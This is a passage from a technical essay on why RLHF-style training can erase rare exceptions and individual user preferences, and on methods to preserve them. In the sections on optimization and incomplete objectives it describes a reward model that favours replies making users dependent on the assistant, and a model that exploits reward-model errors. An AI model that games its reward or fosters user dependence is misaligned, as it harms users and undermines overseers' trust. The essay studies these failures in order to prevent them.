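| Total harm | 100 | 1,000 |

Dangerous suggestions are about 1% of the bad replies but cause 91% of the harm. Halving the number of annoying replies would greatly improve the average score but reduce total harm by less than 5%. A random test of 5,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no dangerous suggestions, and a test needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. An assistant with a million conversations a day would make about 100 dangerous suggestions daily.

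The third premise is therefore sound, but only as a claim that a small component *can* matter this much. If each rare mistake did no more harm than an annoying reply, such mistakes would account for about 1% of the total harm. Pretraining may also make this correction easy to learn, since people have written a great deal about abusive relatives.

### How optimization can magnify an omission

In that example, the harm depends on how many people in danger write to the assistant. Training doesn't affect that number, but it can turn a rare kind of bad reply into the usual one.

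Suppose that in one of every 10,000 replies, the starting model encourages the user to rely on it instead of on friends. Under the intended scoring, such replies get 3 points less than ordinary ones. The reward model has missed this component of the intent and gives them 2 points more than ordinary ones because they sound warm. This mistake adds only 0.0025 to the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's replies. By the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of such a reply by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the trained model gives one more than 99.99% of the time. With β = 1, the share rises only to 0.07%. If the reward model had still missed the component but scored these replies no higher than ordinary ones, training wouldn't have made them more common.

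Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete objectives. They assume the following:

- A person cares about several features of the world, and more of any feature is better.
- The AI's objective leaves out at least one of these features and increases with each of the others.
- Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them.
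- The objective never changes, and the AI eventually pushes it as high as the limits allow.

If the world settles into a final state, every feature omitted from the AI's objective ends at its lowest possible value, because the AI could trade any remaining amount for more of a feature the objective includes. This is not necessarily disastrous, since the person's utility can fall below any given level only if two more conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or very bad, which is typical when each feature brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

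Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the features can't fall below zero, the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and its objective counts only the other two:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | System's objective | Designer's utility |
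|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete objective works well at first and does harm only when the system optimizes it too far. The final loss is moderate here because the omitted features can't fall below zero. The loss would be unlimited only if they could keep falling and each drop freed resources for the features included in the objective. Some human values may behave this way, but the theorem doesn't show which ones.

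The theorem also concerns features that the objective leaves out, whereas training often only reduces their weight. If the system gave diversity and well-being a tenth of their proper weight, the designer's final utility would be 15.5, and with half the weight it would be 19.0. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that, under a modest assumption, a world run by an AI that maximizes the sum of human values and some unrelated goal would still be good. The fragile step is therefore defining the values.

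Reducing a value's weight is less safe without diminishing returns. If each unit of resources always produced the same benefit, the system would put everything into the feature with the highest weight, and a value that kept 90% of its proper weight could get nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The AI could leave every unmentioned feature as it is, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain, but this is hard to do when nobody has listed those features. Or the person could keep updating the objective to favour whichever features currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, the designer would favour revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, and then stop. This guarantees improvement if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and doesn't interfere with them.

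*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that errors in an AI's objective are a fundamental problem, not just the result of poor engineering, much as no contract can cover every situation. If so, the AI's willingness to let people correct it deserves special protection, because as long as it survives, people can restore other missing components when they notice them.

### Whether good values extend to new situations

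If an AI's abilities reach further into unfamiliar situations than its values do, a small gap in its values could grow. This is the central concern of Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*. Millidge argues that values reach further than abilities, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes illustrates this optimistic view in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) with his own firm opposition to a plague that nobody, including him, yet knows how to make.

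Millidge adds that an AI that is unsure about an outcome can treat it as bad. This rule protects against disasters, but it also makes the AI less likely to make exceptions, since the cautious reply to Ana is to recommend a therapist. Millidge also accepts that a model optimized directly against a reward model, without restraint, could find and exploit the reward model's errors. So the two sides disagree less about the fourth premise than about how often such training will happen.

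*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) replies that mistakes in values, unlike mistakes in ability, don't tend to correct themselves. Suppose a model has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually start with 2. Sooner or later a calculation will fail, giving the model a reason to look for the error. But if a model has learned to be kind and also to make people dependent on it, it will judge the second tendency, if it notices it, by the values it already has. There is no equivalent of a failed calculation to give it a reason to change.

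This is persuasive for a model working alone, but an assistant has users who object. Ana can say that the advice is unwelcome, which is the kind of outside signal that, according to the essay, is missing. Her complaint will change the model's behaviour only if the model already gives weight to what people want, but training is fairly likely to instil such a broad disposition.

Experiments suggest that broad dispositions can spread. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same amount of computing power. Training on these traits only in conversations about health also improved behaviour on other subjects.

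However, the training method matters. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), one model read 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that behaved well, and another read documents about AIs that behaved badly. After further training in reasoning, the first model still gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the two did not differ consistently in more realistic chat and agent tests. Neither experiment measured exceptions, so the positive result is evidence that broad values survive but does not show whether finer ones do.

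Byrnes also doubts that an AI's concept of "human flourishing" would extend well to situations that are new to everyone. People judge a strange future by consulting their own reactions to it, so the concept seems to extend easily. An AI without those reactions has only the associations it learned. Models already give sensible answers about science-fiction scenarios, but Byrnes points out that their training text is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. A commenter replies that current models also reason well about somewhat unfamiliar cases. Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine because they imitate people, but he expects reinforcement learning to weaken the influence of that imitation over time.

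### A value or a mistake

Calling Ana's wish idiosyncratic means only that few people share it. She may want plain conversation because she has had years of therapy and finds the advice tiresome. Or she may wrongly believe that therapists report to employers, and would welcome the advice if she knew they don't. Her ratings could be the same in both cases.

Suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and she rejects the advice 95% of the time under either. After twenty rejections they are still equally likely. Now someone corrects the false belief, and she rejects the advice once more. If this last rejection had a 95% chance under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second, the first is now 83% likely.

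A label's rarity is weak evidence that it is mistaken. Byrnes gives "slavery is fine" as an example of a philosophical error, but it was the common view for much of history. A method that discards unusual labels would have discarded the objections to slavery.

The simplest answer is to take people's requests at face value. This respects Ana's authority over her own life and spares the assistant from guessing. But people sometimes ask for things they later regret, and an assistant could create the wish behind a request, for instance by making someone dependent on it.

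Another answer is to consider what she would want if she knew the relevant facts. This deals with her false belief about therapists, but not with the craving of a smoker who knows all the risks.

Reflective endorsement goes further and counts a desire as a person's value only if the person would still want to have it after thinking it over. Byrnes mentions people who take Ozempic because they dislike their own hunger, and says he avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them. On this view, an unwelcome craving is not a value, but Ana's wish is one if she would still endorse it after calm thought.

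The result of this test may depend on how the reflection goes. Byrnes observes that people call some changes of desire brainwashing and others growing wiser, and that a cynic would call the second label a rationalization. A commenter asks whether ancient Egyptians would come to accept modern morality if they thought about it long enough. Modern people would say yes whether or not it was true. If two equally careful courses of reflection led Ana to opposite conclusions, the test would give no single answer.

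Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes considers it philosophically fraught, but thinks something like it may be necessary for an AI that is meant to question human preferences instead of just following them.

None of these tests settles whether an assistant should act on a value, since someone could reflect carefully and still endorse cruelty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should also count it against an action if human communities treat it as wrongful. This would limit which values an assistant serves, whether or not the people who hold them would give them up.

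Yudkowsky points out that improving on present human values requires a standard for what counts as better, and that standard is itself part of human values. A model therefore has to learn both people's values and how people tell a value from a mistake. If it has learned to tell them apart, it can recognise Ana's explanation as a reason to change, even if training erased her exception.

The assistant can reasonably take Ana's request at face value, because a mistake would do little harm and she can change her mind tomorrow. If she asked it never to suggest help, even in an emergency, a mistake could be irreversible, so the assistant would have good reason to check why she was asking.

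## Training methods for keeping exceptions and individual values

A developer who decides to respect Ana's wish still has to make the model follow it. The methods below address different reasons why training can fail to preserve such a wish: poor feedback on rare cases, slow learning, pooled judgements, and flawed labels that keep teaching the model the wrong behaviour. One method, stating the exception in words, mostly avoids the need to learn it from labels.

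### Better feedback where the feedback is wrong

The obvious remedy is to collect more ratings of conversations like Ana's. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how many conversations a developer would need. In a fraction α of conversations, the developer doesn't know which of two policies is right, and each rating points to the right one with probability ½ + ε. Ratings of all other conversations are coin flips. Choosing the wrong policy costs γ. If a flag marks the conversations that matter, the developer can reduce the expected loss to η after drawing, on average, at most

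ln(γ/η) / (2αε²)

conversations. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is 5,000 × ln(γ/η). Reducing the loss to a tenth takes about 11,500 conversations, but people need to rate only the 115 or so that the flag marks.

Without the flag, people would have to rate everything. A simple majority count would need about 1.15 million ratings, because 99 out of 100 add only noise. A better method might need far fewer. Gaikwad also proves that after n conversations no method can guarantee a loss below (γ/4) × exp(−0.00081n), which would allow a tenfold reduction, from γ to γ/10, after about 1,130 conversations. This limit holds with or without a flag, so it doesn't prove that a flag is necessary.

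The flag also has to be precise. If it marks all the relevant conversations but also 5% of the others, only 17% of the marked conversations are relevant, and the majority count needs about 4,100 ratings instead of 115.

A more serious problem is that the developer must know whether the ratings lean towards the right or the wrong answer. Gaikwad describes two scenarios in which the better answer differs. Ratings favour the better answer in one and the worse answer in the other. If there are only two possible answers, the ratings look the same in both scenarios, and collecting more of them can't show which answer is better. The calculation works if the ratings lean towards the right answer, however slightly. If raters judge Ana's conversations by the general rule, 115 more ratings from the same people will only train the model more strongly towards the wrong reply. The new ratings have to come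 from Ana or from someone who knows what she wants.

Gaikwad suggests building a flag by training a classifier to recognise cases where a preference model fails on a small, carefully checked sample. Another suggestion is to look for cases where two preference models disagree, but that would miss mistakes all the raters share, since both models would learn them. The paper describes simulations of these ideas but reports no results. For an assistant already in use, complaints may be the easiest flag to obtain.

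### Changing the speed of learning

If the feedback is right but the model learns the exception too slowly, a developer can give Ana's conversations more weight. Giving them ten times the weight has roughly the same effect as making them ten times as common. In the running example, this raises the eigenvalue of her exception from 0.01 to about 0.1, so the model learns 86% of it by t = 20 instead of 18%. Every wrong rating in those conversations also counts ten times as much. Reweighting can also damage other small components, as it did when a correction for length bias made a reward model favour needless refusals.

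A developer can use preconditioning without knowing which conversations are Ana's. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix before each step, so that training moves further in directions it would otherwise learn slowly. In *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?*, Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) use the input covariance matrix raised to a power p. In a linear model, a direction in which the inputs have variance v is learned at a speed proportional to v^(p+1). Ordinary gradient descent has p = 0. At p = −1, all directions are learned at the same speed, and below −1, low-variance directions are learned fastest.

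Suppose the three components of the running example lie in directions with variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The last column adds random label errors with a mean square of 0.16, all in directions as slow as Ana's exception:

| Power p | Speeds of rule, adjustment and exception | Exception learned by t = 20 | Error, accurate labels | Error, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
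| −0.5 | 1, 0.32, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.0002 | 0.120 |
| −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 0.160 |

Preconditioning preserves the exception with almost no downside when the labels are accurate. But it makes the total error about eleven times as large when they are noisy, because the model learns the noise in the slow directions as fast as it learns the exception.

Yoshida and Nitanda found the same trade-off in small networks trained on 200 noisy examples. Larger values of p gave lower test error when the signal lay in the direction with the most variance, and smaller values did when it lay in the direction with the least. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with faint noise that differed from class to class, so that either the digit or the noise was enough to identify the label. All the training methods they compared scored near the maximum on ordinary test images, so those scores would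 not have shown a developer which feature the network relied on. When the digit and the noise indicated different labels, the methods that did best at following the digit did worst at following the noise.

Their results on later training are more encouraging. After a network had learned one task, they froze its first layer and retrained the rest on a second task whose signal lay in a different direction. The features learned with p = −1 worked best, whichever direction the first task had used. A model pretrained this way might therefore be easier to correct later, but the networks had only two layers and the data were artificial.

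Some developers of language models already use Muon, an optimizer with a similar effect. It adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's independent directions have about the same size. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) shows that, in a simple model of memory, gradient descent learns common and rare items at very unequal rates and Muon reduces the difference, with or without label noise. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon also learns rare classes better than Adam. Part of the advantage may be temporary. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simplified Muon helped minority groups early in training.

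*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines the drawbacks of this approach. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. Simplified Muon takes time proportional to √s, so it finishes learning the weakest patterns first. In one experiment, every image contained a digit and a single bright pixel whose position also revealed the label. Muon began to rely on the pixel earlier than gradient descent did. Muon was better at learning the digit only when the pixel was very bright, because gradient descent then learned the pixel first.

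In another of their experiments, a network had to learn one simple mapping between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations. The network trained with gradient descent learned the common mapping and applied it to the other 35. The one trained with simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but mostly failed on the rest, because it had memorised each combination separately. By analogy, a model trained with simplified Muon might fit all of Ana's rated messages without learning the wish behind them.

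### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Faster learning doesn't help if pooling has already removed the exception from the target. A developer can instead train several reward models. Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), from Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, sorts raters into clusters by the replies they preferred and trains one reward model per cluster. The researchers simulated 60 raters in three groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical replies:

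| | One reward model | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| First group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second group | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The direction of the result is plausible, since no single ranking can satisfy people who want opposite things. Its size means little, because the baseline, a single reward model, did worse than a coin flip. The test set also had only about 240 comparisons, so the fall in the gap could be chance. Gopinadh and colleagues call the second group the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment doesn't test what happens to a small minority. They also didn't train a language model on the rewards.

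MaxMin-RLHF, developed by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, does train one. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, unless the developer already knows the groups, and learns a reward model for each. It then looks for the policy whose lowest group reward is as high as possible:

maximise over policies: the minimum over groups of (expected reward − β × KL divergence)

Training a separate reward model for each group stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but a small group's model has few ratings to learn from. Standard error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so if a group supplies 1% of the ratings, the standard error of its estimates is about ten times as large as if it had supplied them all.

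*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reduces this problem by assuming that groups share most of what they value. The method learns a small set of common traits from everyone's ratings, then uses each group's own ratings only to determine how much weight that group gives each trait. If a reply is described by 1,000 numbers and there are 16 traits, a group's ratings have to determine 16 weights instead of 1,000.

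They compared the two methods on school mathematics problems with simulated preferences. Both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations. The win rate is how often the minority would prefer the model's answer to one from a model trained on the true rewards, so 50% would be as good:

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
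|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Sharing helped when the minority was small and hurt when the minority had enough data to train its own reward model. The results were erratic, though, and MaxMin-RLHF did four times as well with 1% of the data as with 5%, a difference that the amount of data can't explain. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF was ahead at every minority share, by 0.8 to 7.5 points.

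Mukherjee and colleagues also state a guarantee that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This can't be right in general, because a group's weights can be learned only from its own ratings, and the guarantee would cover even a group with no ratings. The weights also can't be negative, so a group that dislikes what everyone else likes needs a trait of its own, which the model must learn mostly from that group's few ratings. Ana is in this position because she objects to advice that most people welcome.

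Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the developer knows who belongs to which group, although they note that the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF could supply this. In *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) infer the groups from users' conversations. They keep two copies of a model, assign each user to the copy that better predicts that user's conversations, retrain both copies and repeat. They used emotional support conversations in which users rated the help they received. Among mostly satisfied users, 94% of comforting replies and 91% of replies with questions, suggestions or information received high ratings. Among the rest, the figures were 44% and 33%. Some dissatisfied users may therefore resemble Ana. But Fu and colleagues defined the minority by low ratings, which can also result from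 bad replies, and they aimed to predict satisfaction, not to improve replies.

A single person's exceptions are the hardest to keep. By the earlier arithmetic, a model would need about 400 of Ana's ratings before it should keep four fifths of her exception, and few users will rate that many replies. Eldagla and colleagues added a personal correction to a shared reward, which wastes less data but brought no reliable gain on real preferences.

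### Putting the exception into words

Ana can avoid most of this by saying what she wants. If the model follows instructions, one sentence in her user profile, "Please don't suggest therapy", replaces hundreds of ratings. A model probably learns to follow users' stated wishes early and well, because this broad pattern appears throughout the training data. Her exception then becomes an input to that large component, instead of a small component the model has to learn separately.

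Profiles also avoid the competition for data that Simon and colleagues proved. A million profiles can each contain a different exception, because the model reads only the profile of the person it is talking to. For exceptions that apply to everyone, such as not advising someone in therapy to find a therapist, developers can use a system prompt or written constitution.

The evidence on how well models follow such statements is mixed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep up with changes in what a user wants, using six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Users occasionally mentioned a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, that had changed some of their preferences, but didn't say what the new preferences were. The model then had to pick, from five options, the reply that suited the user's current preferences. The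 best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, and all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

For two newer models, the researchers removed everything except the relevant conversations, then added one sentence in which the user stated the change:

| Model | Relevant conversations only | With the added sentence |
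|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 58% | 69% |

So one explicit sentence helped a lot, but the models still chose wrongly in a third to a half of cases. These figures understate ordinary performance, because the researchers kept only questions that five other models had got wrong without the history. Some of the intended answers were also debatable. In a check of 60 questions, most human annotators agreed with the intended answer on 87% of them.

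Where a preference appears in the conversation history also matters. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models followed users' preferences less well as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and as more unrelated text separated the preference from the question. Searching the history for relevant passages does not reliably fix this. In HorizonBench, it lowered the accuracy of all five models tested this way, including Claude Opus 4.5, which fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%. A short profile that the model sees every time should work better than a remark made much earlier in the history.

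Written wishes can also become outdated. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about six preferences before and after an event each person had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six preferences had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that stores Ana's request should let her see and change it, and occasionally ask whether it still applies.

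In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested whether models follow their own developers' published specifications. They turned each rule into four prompts, from a plain request to one that pressed the model to break the rule, and had another model judge the replies. For rules stated as strict requirements, Claude Haiku broke the rule in none of 88 tests, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and GPT-4o in 58 of 160. GPT-4o is 16 months older than the version of OpenAI's document used in the test. On a matched subset, the newer GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 31.7% of tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

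OpenAI's document was harder to comply with, which makes the comparison between companies less clear. The two Claude models broke about 19% of the strict requirements in OpenAI's document. The measured rates also depend on the judge, with GPT-4o's ranging from 22.5% to 42.5% across three judges. The study provides little evidence about exceptions, because the rules Rhodes and Singer extracted from the documents tended to lose their qualifiers. A model that correctly applied an exception could therefore be marked as breaking the rule.

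To write an exception, Ana has to know what she wants and be able to describe it. Even then, "Don't suggest therapy" doesn't cover what the assistant should do if she mentions suicide, so the assistant still needs broad values to interpret her request. A written exception works best when it is easy to state and the model already has the concepts to understand it.

### Limiting the total influence of flawed feedback

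A model may have learned something in pretraining about an exception that nobody wrote down, but thousands of flawed labels could erase this knowledge. Abram Demski's essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) proposes a limit on how much such labels can change a student's beliefs. It starts from the worry that a strong enough student with enough labels will learn to imitate its weak supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes.

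Demski's proposal uses virtual evidence. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats an observation as certain and discards every hypothesis that contradicts it. With virtual evidence, a label only multiplies the odds by some factor, such as two. If every label had this much influence, the student would still end up imitating the supervisor, but more slowly. So Demski also requires the influence of successive labels to shrink fast enough that their total stays below a fixed limit.

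Suppose the student starts with odds of 9 to 1 that Ana wants plain conversation, but a supervisor that applies the general rule keeps giving labels that contradict this. If each label halves the odds, ten labels reduce them to 9 to 1,024, a probability below 1%. If instead the first label divides the odds by 2, the second by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, all the labels together can't divide the odds by more than 4, so the probability stays above 69%.

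The limit also applies to correct labels. If the student starts with odds of 1 to 9 on Ana's exception and the supervisor labels it correctly, any number of labels can raise the student's probability only to 31%. A single limit for all feedback would therefore protect what the student already knows but prevent it from learning the rest. A developer would want a low limit for raters who don't know Ana and a much higher one for Ana herself. Demski similarly suggests giving more weight to labels where the supervisor is most likely to be right.

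He offers this as a formal target for training, not a finished method. He says he wrote the details in a hurry, and he doesn't define a label's influence on a neural network, though he compares it to the learning rate. He also doesn't expect the idea to help with superhuman performance or with situations unlike the training data.

### A test of survival

None of these studies measured how much of a known exception was left after ordinary training on imperfect feedback. Average scores can't show this. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a driving model whose average score improves because it predicts routine trips better, even though it responds less safely to rare hazards.

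A developer could directly measure which corrections survive training. Before training, the developer would choose perhaps 20 corrections, including fine-grained corrections and personal wishes, and add examples of each to the training data. Choosing them in advance prevents anyone from picking the ones that happened to survive. For each correction, the developer would hold out cases that are worded differently from the training examples and in which the correction changes the right answer. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that this approach works on a small scale by tracking accuracy on images where the digit and the pixel indicated different answers.

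A second copy of the model, trained without the correction, shows what pretraining and the other examples supply. The learned fraction is then

(rate in the second copy − rate in the trained model) / (rate in the second copy − intended rate)

Suppose the second copy recommends a therapist in 95% of the held-out cases, the trained model does so in 60%, and the right rate is 5%. The learned fraction is then (0.95 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 0.39. With about 120 held-out cases per correction, the margin of error is roughly 0.1 if the second copy's rate and the right rate are known precisely.

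The developer would repeat the measurement at several points in training and with different amounts of label noise. They would test random errors and errors that follow the general rule in separate runs, because collecting more ratings removes only the random ones. They would also compare each exception with a broad rule that applies equally often but contradicts no other rule. If 1% of conversations call for the exception, for example, the comparison might be a rule about medication questions, if those also make up 1%. If the model learns both slowly, the cause is probably rarity, but if it learns only the exception slowly, the likelier cause is the conflict with the general rule.

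The pattern of results would suggest which method to try:

| Result on the held-out cases | Likely cause | Method to try |
|---|---|---|
| The learned fraction keeps rising with training time | Slow learning | Longer training, more weight or preconditioning |
| It levels off, but more examples raise it | Too little data | More ratings of flagged conversations |
| It falls mainly when raters apply the general rule | Systematic error | Feedback from the person concerned, or a written statement |
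| It falls as fewer raters hold the value | Pooling | Separate rewards or user profiles |
| It starts high and falls during training | Flawed labels overriding pretraining | A limit on their influence |
| It is high, but strangers' replies change too | The correction has spread | A penalty on changes to other replies |

The last row requires held-out messages from strangers, for whom the correction would be wrong. Developers should also take some of the corrections from users' complaints, because a list written only by developers will leave out the exceptions they haven't thought of.
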